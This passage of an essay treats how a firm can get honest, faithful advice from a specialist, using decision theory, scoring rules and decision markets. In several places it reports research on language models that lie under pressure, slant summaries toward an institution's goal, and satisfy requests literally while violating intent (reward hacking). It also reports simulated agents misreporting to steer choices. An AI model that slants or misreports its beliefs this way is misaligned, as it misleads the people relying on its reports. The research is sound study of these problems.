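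A more common problem is that advisers may share evidence. Suppose the firm would have put the chance of a successful migration at 0.5, and two advisers each say 0.7. If the advisers ran separate tests whose errors are unrelated, the firm should raise its estimate to about 0.84. If they read the same test report, the firm should raise it only to 0.7. The firm can't tell these cases apart from the two estimates alone, so it has to ask what evidence each adviser used.

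The report can convey this without free-form prose. Della Penna points to research by Frongillo and colleagues on structured questions that recover what a single forecast leaves out. For example, the firm could have asked each adviser which date format he had found. But someone first has to realise that the date format matters, and often only the adviser can.

### Options that nobody had listed

The firm asked about migrating and patching. The specialist might suggest a staged migration, in which the firm moves its billing to the new platform first and keeps the old system running until billing works. He puts the chance that this first stage succeeds at 0.8. If it does, the firm moves everything else, and the whole system will be working in a year with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the firm patches the old system after all, with a 0.1 chance of success. The overall probability is

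0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Running both systems for a while costs 4, so the staged migration is worth 70, compared with 60 for migrating all at once and 10 for patching. Even perfect forecasts for the two original options would not have led the firm to consider a staged migration. Once the firm is considering it, ordinary probabilities can describe it, so the specialist's main contribution is to describe the migration clearly enough for the firm to carry it out.

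People often leave waiting for more information off the list of options. Hanson's solution to the harder coin problem depends on including it. But waiting helps only if the information could change the choice. The further tests that were worth 90 dollars to a forecaster paid by the quadratic rule would be worth nothing to a firm choosing only between migrating all at once and patching. They would move the chance of a successful migration to either 0.9 or 0.3, and the firm would migrate either way, because even 0.3 is better than 0.1.

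### Whether enough probabilities would do

Someone who favours forecasts can reply that all this calls for more probabilities, not for something other than probabilities. Let the specialist report, for each option a, the probability of each outcome o if the firm imposes that option. Let the firm attach a value u(o) to each outcome. The expected value of an option is then

V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o),

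where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the firm should choose the option with the highest V.

This reply is correct for any fixed list of options, including the date formats. An adviser who found format 0 in the database could report that the probability of a mismatch is 0 if the platform uses format 0 and 1 if it uses format 1. The firm could then get its answer by combining this report with the other adviser's knowledge of the platform. So advice in such cases can be reduced to several probabilities, but not to the probability of one event.

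A firm with two options and a known objective needs only one number to choose between them, the difference between their expected values. In the original example, that difference is 50 in favour of migrating. But it isn't the probability of an event, and nobody can check it directly against what happens, because the firm will see the result of only one option.

In practice, a full set of probabilities would be unmanageable. The firm in Della Penna's migration example has five criteria. If each could turn out in three ways, there are 243 possible outcomes, and a complete report on three options would contain 726 separate probabilities. If the firm had private knowledge about its budget, it would need a new set for each budget it might have. The specialist has to decide which of these probabilities matter, and he can do that only if he knows what the firm wants.

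A complete table would also leave out any option nobody had thought to list. The firm couldn't tell from the table whether the specialist had tested anything or had guessed all 726 numbers. If a second specialist supplied a different table, the firm would have to ask both for their reasons.

### A report template

In Della Penna's example, providers submit reports that include a plan, conditional forecasts, references, caveats and proposed milestones. The client then turns each report into an official record of its claims, assumptions, dependencies and sources. Human readers can still see unsupported persuasive language, but it doesn't count as evidence.

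The template below adapts this list to the firm and its specialist and adds rows for what would change the recommendation and for the specialist's own interests.

| The report should give | In the migration example |
|---|---|
| **The objective** | A system that works a year from now is worth 100 and one that doesn't is worth 0, minus any extra costs. |
| **The options** | Migrate all at once; patch; or move billing first, keep the old system running until billing works, and patch if it doesn't. The specialist added the staged option. |
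| **The recommendation** | Staged migration. |
| **The chance of success if a coin toss chose the option** | All at once: 0.6. Patching: 0.1. Staged: 0.74. |
| **The expected value** | All at once: 60. Patching: 10. Staged: 70, after 4 for running both systems. |
| **The basis for the causal claims** | Tests on a copy of this firm's system. The specialist did not use other firms' success rates, because strong firms migrate more often. |
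| **Evidence the firm can inspect** | Logs from the test migration and from restoring a backup, with a note of any results that came from another adviser. |
| **Assumptions and gaps** | The database uses date format 0. The specialist assumes that the platform does too, but only the vendor can confirm it. |
| **Milestones** | Billing works on the new platform within eight weeks: 0.8. If it does, the whole system works in a year: 0.9. If it doesn't: 0.1. |
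| **What would change the recommendation** | Migrate all at once if the first stage has less than a 0.675 chance of success, or if running both systems would cost more than 14. |
| **The specialist's interests** | He values the work at 20 if the firm migrates in either way, and earns nothing if it patches. |

The row on what would change the recommendation lets the firm use knowledge the specialist lacks. If its finance department expects running both systems to cost 20, the firm can reject the staged plan without redoing the analysis. The milestones give the firm an early check, because it will know within eight weeks whether billing works. One failure wouldn't prove the 0.8 estimate wrong, but a specialist who repeatedly gives first stages a 0.8 chance of success is overstating it if half of them fail over many projects.

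Asking for reasons is risky. Deimen and Szalay's politician did better by asking her expert only for his conclusion, because he would have distorted findings she could not check. The evidence row should therefore contain only things the firm can inspect, such as logs. If a biased specialist has no such evidence, filling in the other rows will not make his report more believable.

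## Stating the objective and judging whether a report is faithful to it

The specialist's report begins with the firm's objective because nobody can judge the recommendation without it. Judging whether the specialist has served the firm faithfully requires knowing what he believed, what he wrote and what the firm had told him it wanted.

### Two definitions

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a recommendation truthful if no other action has a higher expected value, given the expert's beliefs and the principal's utility function. If the principal will learn something privately before she acts, such as next year's budget, the expert recommends an action for each thing she might learn, and each must be the best one for that case. He also predicts the outcome of the action he recommends, and that prediction is truthful if it matches his belief. A specialist who believes 0.6 for migrating and 0.1 for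 patching can therefore report truthfully by saying "migrate, 0.6", without mentioning patching.

Della Penna starts from a set of published rules, the "constitution", which state the principal's objective, the available actions, what counts as admissible and how the adviser earns his pay. Let s be the adviser's signal and r his report. Under the rules, the report produces an official record, h(r). The signal ought to produce a certain record too, φ(s). The report is faithful if

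h(r) = φ(s).

When the rules require a recommendation, φ(s) includes the best option for the stated objective, given the adviser's beliefs after seeing his signal.

The definitions agree when the rules require only a recommendation. Della Penna's is broader because the rules can also require evidence, assumptions and caveats, and a report that omits them is then unfaithful even if its recommendation is right. The definitions also treat mistakes differently. A specialist who misreads his own tests and reports what he sincerely concludes is truthful under Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, which considers only his beliefs. Della Penna's model assumes that advisers reason correctly from their signals, so on a strict reading the specialist's report is unfaithful. Someone judging a person's honesty should compare the report with that person's beliefs and treat the misreading as a separate fault.

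The firm cannot use either definition to check a report, because only the specialist knows his signal and his beliefs. This is why the way the firm pays him matters so much.

### From the report to the official record

Della Penna calls the step from r to h(r) "hardening". Suppose the specialist writes: "Our award-winning team recommends migration. In ten trial runs on a copy of your system, six worked. If you patch instead, I would give it one chance in ten." The official record would omit the award and contain a recommendation to migrate, a 0.6 chance of success if the firm migrates, a 0.1 chance if it patches, and a reference to ten trials with six successes.

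A second specialist might discuss patching first and write "60%" and "10%". His report would produce the same record, so the two specialists count as having sent the same report. Della Penna proves that if the decision, the pay and the written explanation depend only on official records, swapping one faithful wording for another changes none of them. The proof is short, since equal inputs give equal outputs. The hard part is building a step that gives reports with the same meaning the same record. Della Penna suggests testing this step by holding the facts fixed while varying the order, the presentation and any instructions hidden in the text.

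Extraction can also lose things that matter, such as qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. The models tested are now old, but the newer ones among them tended to do worse. In the firm's case, "six of ten trials worked on a copy without the archive" might become "six of ten trials worked".

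Conditional predictions are also at risk because a filter for verifiable claims could delete them. *DecMetrics* (2025), which breaks texts into single claims in order to check them, treats hypotheticals as unverifiable. That makes sense for fact-checking, but a similar filter could remove a prediction such as "if you patch instead, one chance in ten". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers the useful standard that an extracted claim must make sense on its own and mean the same as it did in context. "The chance of success is 0.1" fails this standard because the reader can't tell what the 0.1 applies to.

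The firm can catch most such losses by showing the specialist the official record and asking him to correct it before anyone acts on it.

### The same beliefs, a different recommendation

So far the firm has counted only success, worth 100. Now suppose that a failed migration would also cost it something, because it could not send invoices while it rebuilt the old system. A failed patch costs nothing extra. The specialist still believes 0.6 and 0.1. (The staged migration is left out here to keep the arithmetic short.)

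| Cost of a failed migration | Value of migrating | Value of patching | Faithful recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | Migrate |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | Migrate |
| 125 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 150 | 0 | 10 | Patch |

In the last row, migrating is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. The specialist's beliefs are the same in every row, but the recommendation that was faithful in the first row would be unfaithful in the last.

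The firm should therefore date its objective and keep a copy, so that it can later judge the advice against the objective the specialist was working from. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI agents, called a mandate, which sets out the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints, and which the principal can revoke. The firm should list its risk tolerance separately, because the table uses expected values, which would mislead a firm that could not survive a loss of 150.

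The options tie at a cost of exactly 125. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that several reports are truthful in that case, so a specialist who earns money from migration can truthfully recommend it. Della Penna's φ assigns each signal a single correct record, so the rules need a way to break ties, such as "prefer the option that is easier to undo". Near-ties matter more in practice. At a cost of 124, migrating is worth 10.4 and patching 10. Recommending patching is strictly unfaithful, but the firm loses only 0.4, and nobody should treat it like a recommendation that loses the firm 50.

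### The stated objective and the intended one

Suppose the firm forgot to mention the invoices, so its published objective gives 100 for success and nothing else. The specialist recommends migrating. His recommendation is faithful to the stated objective, though it is wrong given the firm's real interests.

Della Penna reads the objective literally and accepts that a well-designed system can faithfully implement a bad constitution. Concerns about welfare, fairness or the law therefore have to go into the published rules. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which concerns AI agents, instead treats a user's request as a lossy version of what the user has in mind, and counts an agent as having failed if it satisfies the request to the letter but violates the intent. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not have to choose between these views, because their definition uses the principal's actual utility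 function and so leaves no gap between what she states and what she wants.

Objectives stated in practice always have gaps. In economics, a complete contract is one that fits the agent's behaviour to the principal's objectives in every possible state of the world. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems and concludes that nobody can write such a contract for them. A firm writing a contract for a specialist can do little better.

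A gap in the objective does the most damage when the adviser is good at his job. Suppose the specialist has ten days to divide between finishing the migration sooner and building a way back to the old system, and the objective mentions only the finishing date. A faithful plan spends all ten days on finishing sooner, whereas a less skilled specialist might have left a way back by accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a principal who cares about many attributes of the world and an agent who has limited resources and an objective that covers only some of those attributes. They give the exact conditions under which optimising the incomplete objective indefinitely makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. A consultant writing one plan is far from that limit, but he too has reason to neglect whatever the objective omits.

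Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can do better if she updates the objective over time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes two ways to arrange this from contract economics. The parties can plan to renegotiate once they know more, or they can name a third party to fill the gaps. The firm would naturally revise the objective when it learns whether billing works on the new platform.

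A specialist who suspects that the firm has misstated its aim could quietly recommend patching. Under Della Penna's definition that is unfaithful, even if the firm would have thanked him. There is good reason to be this strict, because the firm cannot tell a well-meant correction from a self-serving one. A specialist who values migration work at 20 could just as easily decide that the firm must secretly want modern technology. But if he recommends migrating without mentioning his suspicion, the firm may lose 150.

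He can avoid both problems in two sentences: "On your stated objective, migrate. If a failed migration would cost you more than 125, patch." He doesn't have to guess what the firm wants, and the firm can see where it has to use its own judgment. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which is about AI systems designed to remain open to correction, gives a similar answer in a series of short stories. An agent whose principal tells it to kick a puppy asks why before doing anything. But the same agent, when told to, sets up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent, so a policy of asking works only if the agent notices that something is wrong.

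It is sensible to judge the recommendation against the stated objective, the only one both sides could read beforehand, and to require the report to disclose any suspected gaps. A specialist who notices the missing invoices and keeps quiet is then unfaithful by the literal standard too, although proving that he noticed is as hard as proving any other belief.

The firm can also test its wording before publishing it. Della Penna proposes measuring how much the decision changes between two versions of the rules. If one wording leads to migration 70% of the time and a paraphrase leads to it 45% of the time, the difference is 0.25. A difference that large is desirable if the firm meant to change its aim, but worrying if it thought the two versions meant the same thing, because the choice then depends on phrasing.

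### Finding the cause of a bad result

The firm migrates as advised, but a year later the system doesn't work. There are five possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad luck** | The chance of success really was 0.6. | The tests were sound, and about 60% of his other 0.6 forecasts came true. |
| **Honest error** | He believed 0.6, but his tests left out the largest database and the chance was 0.3. | A second specialist reads the same logs and disagrees. His past mistakes go in both directions. |
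| **Misreported belief** | He believed 0.3 and wrote 0.6. | His notes or messages contain a different number. His past mistakes favour migration, but only where he earned from it. |
| **Recommendation that doesn't follow** | He wrote 0.3 for migrating and 0.4 for patching, and recommended migrating. | The firm can redo the arithmetic. |
| **Badly stated objective** | He honestly reported 0.6 and 0.1, but the firm hadn't mentioned the 150. | The firm's loss includes something the published objective leaves out, and adding it reverses the recommendation. |

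The firm should start with the easiest checks, first comparing the official record with what the specialist wrote, in case the extraction step introduced the mistake. It should then recompute the recommendation from the reported probabilities and the objective in force at the time. One case is enough to show that a report recommends an option that ranks second on its own numbers.

One case can often reveal a bad objective as well. Here the firm adds the cost of the lost invoices and finds that patching is the better option. Almost any failure brings some loss that looks important afterwards, so the firm has to be honest about whether it cared about this cost beforehand. Old budgets and minutes are better evidence of that than memory.

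The other three causes can look identical in a single case. Suppose the specialist reports a 0.6 chance of success and recommends migrating, and the migration fails. Before this, the firm thought there was a 10% chance that the true probability of success was only 0.3 when he reported 0.6. A failure has a probability of 0.7 if his forecasts are inflated in this way and 0.4 if they are accurate, so one failure raises the firm's suspicion from 10% to just 16%. If he has given 20 firms a 0.6 chance and only six succeeded, the suspicion rises from 10% to about 81%.

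With twenty cases, the firm can thus tell bad luck from bad numbers, but not whether the specialist believed the numbers. To judge that, it needs evidence of what he thought before he had a reason to say something else. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) describes MASK, a benchmark that elicits what a language model believes and then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. The firm can copy this method by having the specialist lodge his estimates with a third party before he learns whether he can bid for the work. If he lodges 0.3 and later reports 0.6 without any new tests, he should have to explain the change.

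However, a specialist whose commission has made him sincerely optimistic will lodge 0.6 and report 0.6, and his mistakes will still favour migration. The firm then has enough evidence to stop hiring him, but not to conclude that he lied.

The firm should put some of its successes through the same checks, because people don't usually investigate a system that works. A specialist who believes the migration has a 0.3 chance of success but reports 0.6 should still expect it to succeed three times in ten, and in those cases the false report would probably go unnoticed.

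### True but misleading reports

Suppose the specialist writes "six trial migrations worked" and leaves out the four that failed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls this paltering, which means misleading with a technically true statement by intentionally omitting key context. If he also recommends migrating and predicts 0.6, his report is still truthful in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sense, which covers only recommendations and predictions. Whether it is truthful in Della Penna's sense depends on the rules. He could argue that he followed a rule to "report your trials", but not one to "report every trial you ran, including failures".

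An adviser can slant a report without leaving anything out. Giannouris and colleagues gave 12 language-model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution that wanted a particular result, such as more customers for a financial product. The summaries written for the institution still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. But the chance that a favourable fact came before an adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and all 12 configurations shifted their wording towards the institution's goal, for example by writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900.

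The scenarios are artificial, and a language model judged the wording. Still, the result suggests that an official record would remove most of the slant in this experiment, because a good extraction step discards the order and the "just". It would not recover the four missing trials, because the record can't contain what the report leaves out.

An honest report can mislead. In the server example, the firm knows that the specialist always adds 0.1. If he instead reports the right amount, 0.5, the firm will still subtract 0.1 and order 0.4. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes lying from deceiving. A message is a lie if it departs from the agreed language, and it is deceptive if it leaves the reader with a belief that differs from what the sender himself expects. The paper then analyzes a sender who wants the reader to think he has good news, but who incurs a penalty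 c for lying and a penalty e for deceiving.

The answer depends on how well the language fits the facts. In the model, the literally correct message is the sender's information plus some noise, much as a job applicant's grades reflect ability imperfectly. The four cases below are worked out from the model's equations, assuming a perfectly informed sender and as much noise in the language as there is uncertainty about the state.

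| Penalty for lying, c | Penalty for deceiving, e | Average exaggeration | Reader's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 1% |

Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of the state. A heavy penalty for lying nearly eliminates exaggeration, but the sender then sticks to the official wording and passes on its defects. A penalty for deceiving makes him correct for those defects, so the reader learns more, even though the message is further from the literal truth. In the last row, the reader learns almost everything, but the sender incurs heavy penalties for exaggerating and would probably leave if he could. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that adding a penalty for messages that are both untrue and deceptive can preserve nearly all the information while keeping the sender's total penalties small.

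All of this assumes a reader who knows how much the sender exaggerates and subtracts it exactly. The naive clients in Ottaviani's model take recommendations literally, so an exaggeration of 9.1 would harm them badly, and a rule against literal untruths protects them. The firm's choice of rule also depends on what it can enforce. It can check a lie against the logs, but to prove deception it must show what it believed after reading the report. It can create that evidence by writing back, "We take you to mean that six of six trials worked. Is that right?" If the report was misleading on this point, a specialist who says yes has now made a false statement.

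### Deliberately simple advice

An expert may leave out a condition even when he wants exactly what his client wants. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models this with public health officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic in mind. In the model, an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and the expert can say "do it" or "do it if you see X". X helps to predict whether the action is good only if the expert is competent, and he doesn't know whether he is.

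Suppose there is an even chance that the expert is competent, and that a competent expert's condition leads to the right choice 90% of the time. Conditional advice is then right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple advice "do it". But conditional advice also affects the client's belief that the expert is competent, which rises from 0.5 to 0.64 if the advice turns out right and falls to 0.17 if it turns out wrong. Simple advice leaves that belief at 0.5 either way.

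Suppose the client will rehire the adviser only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to be competent. He is then certain to be rehired if he gives simple advice, but has a 70% chance if he gives conditional advice. Let a correct choice be worth 1 to him and the next job w. Conditional advice raises the chance of a correct choice by 0.2 but lowers his chance of being rehired by 0.3, so he leaves the condition out whenever w is above two thirds. Offering a more valuable job therefore makes the problem worse. The client can remove his reason for leaving the condition out by guaranteeing the next job or by making clear that there won't be one.

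Oesterheld and Conitzer define a truthful expert as one who names the best action for each thing the client might observe before acting, so "do it" is not a truthful recommendation here if she could observe X first. She is unlikely to find out because, as Davies points out, a client who doesn't know which conditions matter cannot blame a bad result on a missing one. Of the causes in the table, she would probably blame bad luck.

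Some simple advice is still faithful to the objective. Clients make mistakes when they check conditions, and if this one misread X a quarter of the time, conditional advice would be right only 60% of the time. If she misread it half the time, the condition would be worthless. A specialist can properly drop a condition when the burden of checking it would outweigh the benefit to the client, provided that the stated objective counts that burden. The client can't tell whether a condition was dropped for this reason or to protect the expert's reputation, so she should ask, "Is there anything I could find out before acting that would change your recommendation?" An expert who left out a condition to protect his reputation would have to say something false to answer no, even though his report may have contained no false statement.

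## Paying for predictions that influence the choice

The firm wants a probability of success for each option before it chooses, but it will see the result of only the one it picks. The quadratic rule fails here because the specialist's report affects which result the firm sees.

### How an adviser gains by steering

Suppose the firm promises to take whichever option has the higher reported probability and to pay the quadratic score on that option alone. The specialist believes the probabilities are 0.6 for migrating and 0.1 for patching. Assume for now that he doesn't care which one the firm chooses. If he reports honestly, the firm migrates and his expected score is −0.24. If he reports 0.05 for migrating and 0.1 for patching, the firm patches and his expected score is −0.09. At 1,000 dollars per unit of score, lying raises his expected pay by 150 dollars and moves the firm from an option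 worth 60 to one worth 10.

He prefers patching because its result is easier to predict. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is lowest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. He therefore earns as much from an almost certain failure as from an almost certain success.

His track record would not reveal that his claim about migrating was false. If 100 firms patched on his advice, about 10 would succeed, as he predicted, and nobody would test the claim about migrating. His average score would also be better than an honest rival's, so a client who compared scores would hire the wrong specialist.

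Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested for this behaviour in simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent drew a ball from one of two urns and then reported how likely each urn was to be the mostly red kind. The program always picked the urn with the higher final report, and paid the agent for improving the forecast for that urn. Some agents learned to report too low a probability for the urn they knew nothing about, so that the program would pick the other one. Most learned to report accurately, even though they earned less. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that a false report increases the agent's payment only if it is false enough to change the choice, so an agent that learns in small steps may never find one that does. A human specialist can work out how far to misreport with a little arithmetic.

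### Adding a bonus for success

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that other scoring rules share this problem with the quadratic rule. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates their result as saying that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee an honest report on the best option if the principal always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it pays as much for correctly predicting failure as for correctly predicting success.

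With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a bowl-shaped function of p, the probability of success. If the rule treats the outcomes symmetrically, the score is lowest at one half, so he would rather forecast an option with a 0.25 chance of success than one with a 0.5 chance. In Othman and Sandholm's example, which uses a logarithmic score, he reports 0.2 for the better option so that the decision maker chooses the other, which raises his expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

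They could still construct a rule that works by giving up symmetry. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, derive the same rule from a more general theorem. If the adviser reports q for the chosen option, he gets 2q − q² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails. This is the quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 for success. His expected pay is

p² − (q − p)²,

so honesty about the chosen option is still best, and an honest report now pays p². That is 0.36 if the firm migrates and 0.01 if it patches, so the specialist wants the firm to choose the better option.

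A smaller bonus works only in some cases. With a bonus of 0.5, his expected payment would be −0.06 for an option with a 0.2 chance of success and about −0.02 for one with a 0.05 chance, so he would steer the firm to the worse option. If outcomes have different values, Chen and Kash's version pays 2Uu − U², where U is the expected value he reported for the chosen option and u is the value of the actual outcome. The value scale must start at zero or above, because otherwise a large expected loss would pay as much as an equally large expected gain.

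The bonus does not make the figure for the rejected option reliable. The specialist expects 0.36 whether he reports 0.1, 0.5 or 0 for patching. Suppose he reports 0, and the firm then learns that migrating will cost 55 more than patching. Patching is now the better option but appears to be worth nothing, so the firm makes the wrong choice.

No payment formula can fix this while the firm always takes the option that looks best. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalises Othman and Sandholm's result by showing that, under any proper rule, predictions for untaken actions can affect the forecaster's pay only by influencing which action the principal takes. The paper also proves that some rules reward honesty about the chosen action and never give the forecaster a reason to mislead the principal about which action is best.

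The bonus also fails when several experts forecast in turn and each is paid for improving on the previous forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing by saying so, because the manager will hire B, whose forecast the expert has not improved. If he instead reports 70% for A and less than 70% for B, the manager will hire A, and the expert expects to be paid for correcting A's forecast. A bonus for success would not stop him, because it would add the same amount to his score and the previous expert's, and he is paid the difference between the two.

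### Choosing at random and adjusting the score

The firm must sometimes patch in order to get an honest figure for patching. If it never did, the specialist's pay could not depend on how patching turned out, so he would have no reason to report one figure rather than another. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker must choose every option with positive probability to create a strict incentive for honesty about all of them.

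Randomising alone does not stop the specialist from gaining by steering, because his report still influences which option the firm is likely to take. Suppose the firm takes the option with the higher report with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and still pays the ordinary quadratic score. The honest report has an expected score of −0.225, and reporting 0.05 and 0.1 instead raises it to −0.135.

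The remedy is to divide each score by the probability with which the firm took that action. A score on the option with probability 0.1 is then multiplied by ten, and a score on the other by about 1.1. Each option contributes its probability times its score divided by that same probability, so the probabilities cancel. The expected total is

−(q₁ − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁) − (q₂ − p₂)² − p₂(1 − p₂),

where 1 stands for migrating and 2 for patching. This is what the specialist would expect if the firm could carry out both options and score both predictions. Honesty brings −0.33, and reporting 0.05 for migrating brings −0.63.

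Choosing at random means the firm sometimes takes the worse option, which lowers its expected value from 60 to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55. It also makes the specialist's pay much more variable. Once in a hundred times, the firm will patch and the patch will succeed. His honest forecast of 0.1 then scores −0.81 × 10 = −8.1, a loss of 8,100 dollars. If the firm chooses at random less often, it loses less expected value, but the specialist's pay varies more.

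| Probability of taking the lower-rated option | Firm's expected value | Multiplier for scores on that option | Standard deviation of an honest specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 59.5 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 59.95 | 1,000 | 8.1 |

If the firm were committed to migrating and used the ordinary quadratic rule, the standard deviation would be about 0.10.

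Chen and Kash give another rule that avoids the large multipliers when there are only two outcomes. The firm chooses each option with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, so here it migrates with probability 6/7. If the chosen option succeeds, the firm pays the specialist twice the sum of the reported probabilities, minus the sum of their squares. If it fails, the specialist owes the firm the sum of their squares. An honest specialist therefore gets 1.03 for a success and −0.37 for a failure. His expected pay falls by the squared error in each of his two reports, so reporting both honestly is strictly best. The firm's expected value is 52.9, a little lower than with the 0.9 and 0.1 rule.

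Both rules depend on the firm obeying the draw. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Under the 0.9 and 0.1 rule, the specialist can again gain by steering once he thinks the firm will obey a draw for the lower-rated option less than about half the time. The firm should therefore first remove any option it would refuse to carry out, then let someone else conduct the draw.

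A principal also has little reason of its own to randomise. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a principal who chooses both the decision rule and the score, and finds that the rule that is best for the principal's welfare removes the incentive for honesty. Randomising is easier for a company with a hundred similar branches, which could migrate ninety and patch ten as a pilot scheme.

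Large multipliers are also a problem for a specialist who dislikes risk. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that moves a decision market organiser's risk to a third party, but this does not protect the forecaster. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) looks for rules with bounded payments that also encourage research, but in a setting where the principal always observes the event, so it does not deal with steering.

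### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

So far the specialist has cared only about his score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers a forecaster who also benefits from one of the decisions. In his example, a mayor is choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

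Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.4, and the kickback is worth 0.2 units of score. A forecaster who believes 0.3 loses only 0.01 in expected score by reporting 0.4, and gains the kickback. The mayor can remove this temptation by paying the quadratic score and deducting 0.2 whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the score influences his report. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for this problem is an ordinary proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision.

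Paying the forecaster only for what he gives up is not enough. If he gets a flat fee plus 0.2 whenever the mayor chooses the park, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to be accurate.

The mayor must also know how large the kickback is. If it is really worth 0.25 and she deducts 0.2, he still gains 0.05 when she rents the hall. He will then exaggerate whenever he believes the chance of rain is between about 0.18 and 0.4, because raising his report to 0.4 lowers his expected score by less than 0.05. If she multiplies the score by ten, he will exaggerate only between about 0.33 and 0.4. The remaining mistakes do her little harm, since she is almost indifferent between the park and the hall when the chance of rain is near 0.4. Boutilier derives general limits on the loss and shows that the score needs to be steep only near the points where the decision changes.

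In Boutilier's model, the mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. But the firm doesn't find out how a rejected option would have turned out, so it needs to combine the deduction with a remedy for steering. If the specialist profits from migration work, the firm can deduct that profit whenever it migrates and use the bonus or the adjusted scores for the rest of his pay. He has good reason to understate the profit, so the firm should estimate it from another source, such as competing bids.

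### Scoring against a test instead of the outcome

The firm can avoid the problem of the unseen outcome by paying for predictions of something it will see whichever option it takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests using the principal's own signal. For example, the firm could run a small test of each option, keep the results sealed and ask the specialist to predict them. After he reports, the firm opens the results, pays him and chooses the option that now looks best. His pay does not depend on that choice, so he has nothing to gain by steering it and the firm need not randomise.

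In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, a test gives a favourable signal two thirds of the time if the option would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. If an option has probability p of succeeding, its test is favourable with probability (1 + p)/3. The specialist should therefore report 0.53 for the migration test and 0.37 for the patching test, and the firm can work back to success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1.

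These incentives are weaker because the test is unreliable. An error in p produces an error one third as large in the predicted test result, so it costs the specialist one ninth as much. Reporting as if migration had a 0.05 chance of success costs him 0.03, compared with 0.30 if the firm could score him on the outcome itself. The firm would have to multiply the payments by nine to give him the same incentive to be careful.

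A bigger weakness is that the specialist is paid to predict the test result. If the firm tests the migration on a copy of its system that lacks the archive, and he knows the archive will make the real migration fail, he does best to predict a favourable test and keep quiet about the archive. Wang and Pfeiffer rule this out by assuming that the principal's signal is of the same kind as the advisers' signals and that all the signals are independent given the true outcome.

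Wang and Pfeiffer propose two alternatives for a principal who has no signal of her own. She can give one adviser a share of her profit, so that he wants to tell her what he knows, and pay the others to predict his signal. Or she can ask two advisers for their signals and reward them for agreeing, using their answers on earlier tasks to penalise agreement that carries no information. Both alternatives require that the advisers not collude. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated only the version in which the principal has her own signal, and there the learning agents did about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information.

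### Paying two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to hire two forecasters and pay each one their own score on the chosen option minus the other's. If both report honestly, each gets zero whichever option the firm chooses. Patching is easier to predict than migrating, but that raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the firm towards it.

The firm must also decide what to do when the forecasters disagree. Under Hudson's "optimistic" rule, it believes the higher report for each option and takes the option with the highest report. Suppose both forecasters falsely put migration at 0.05. Either of them can switch to 0.6, which makes the firm migrate, and expect to gain 0.30 at the other's expense. Now suppose both falsely put patching at 0.9. The firm will patch, and either of them can switch to 0.1 and expect to gain 0.64. Neither pair of false reports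 is therefore an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the firm takes its best option and both forecasters report honestly on it.

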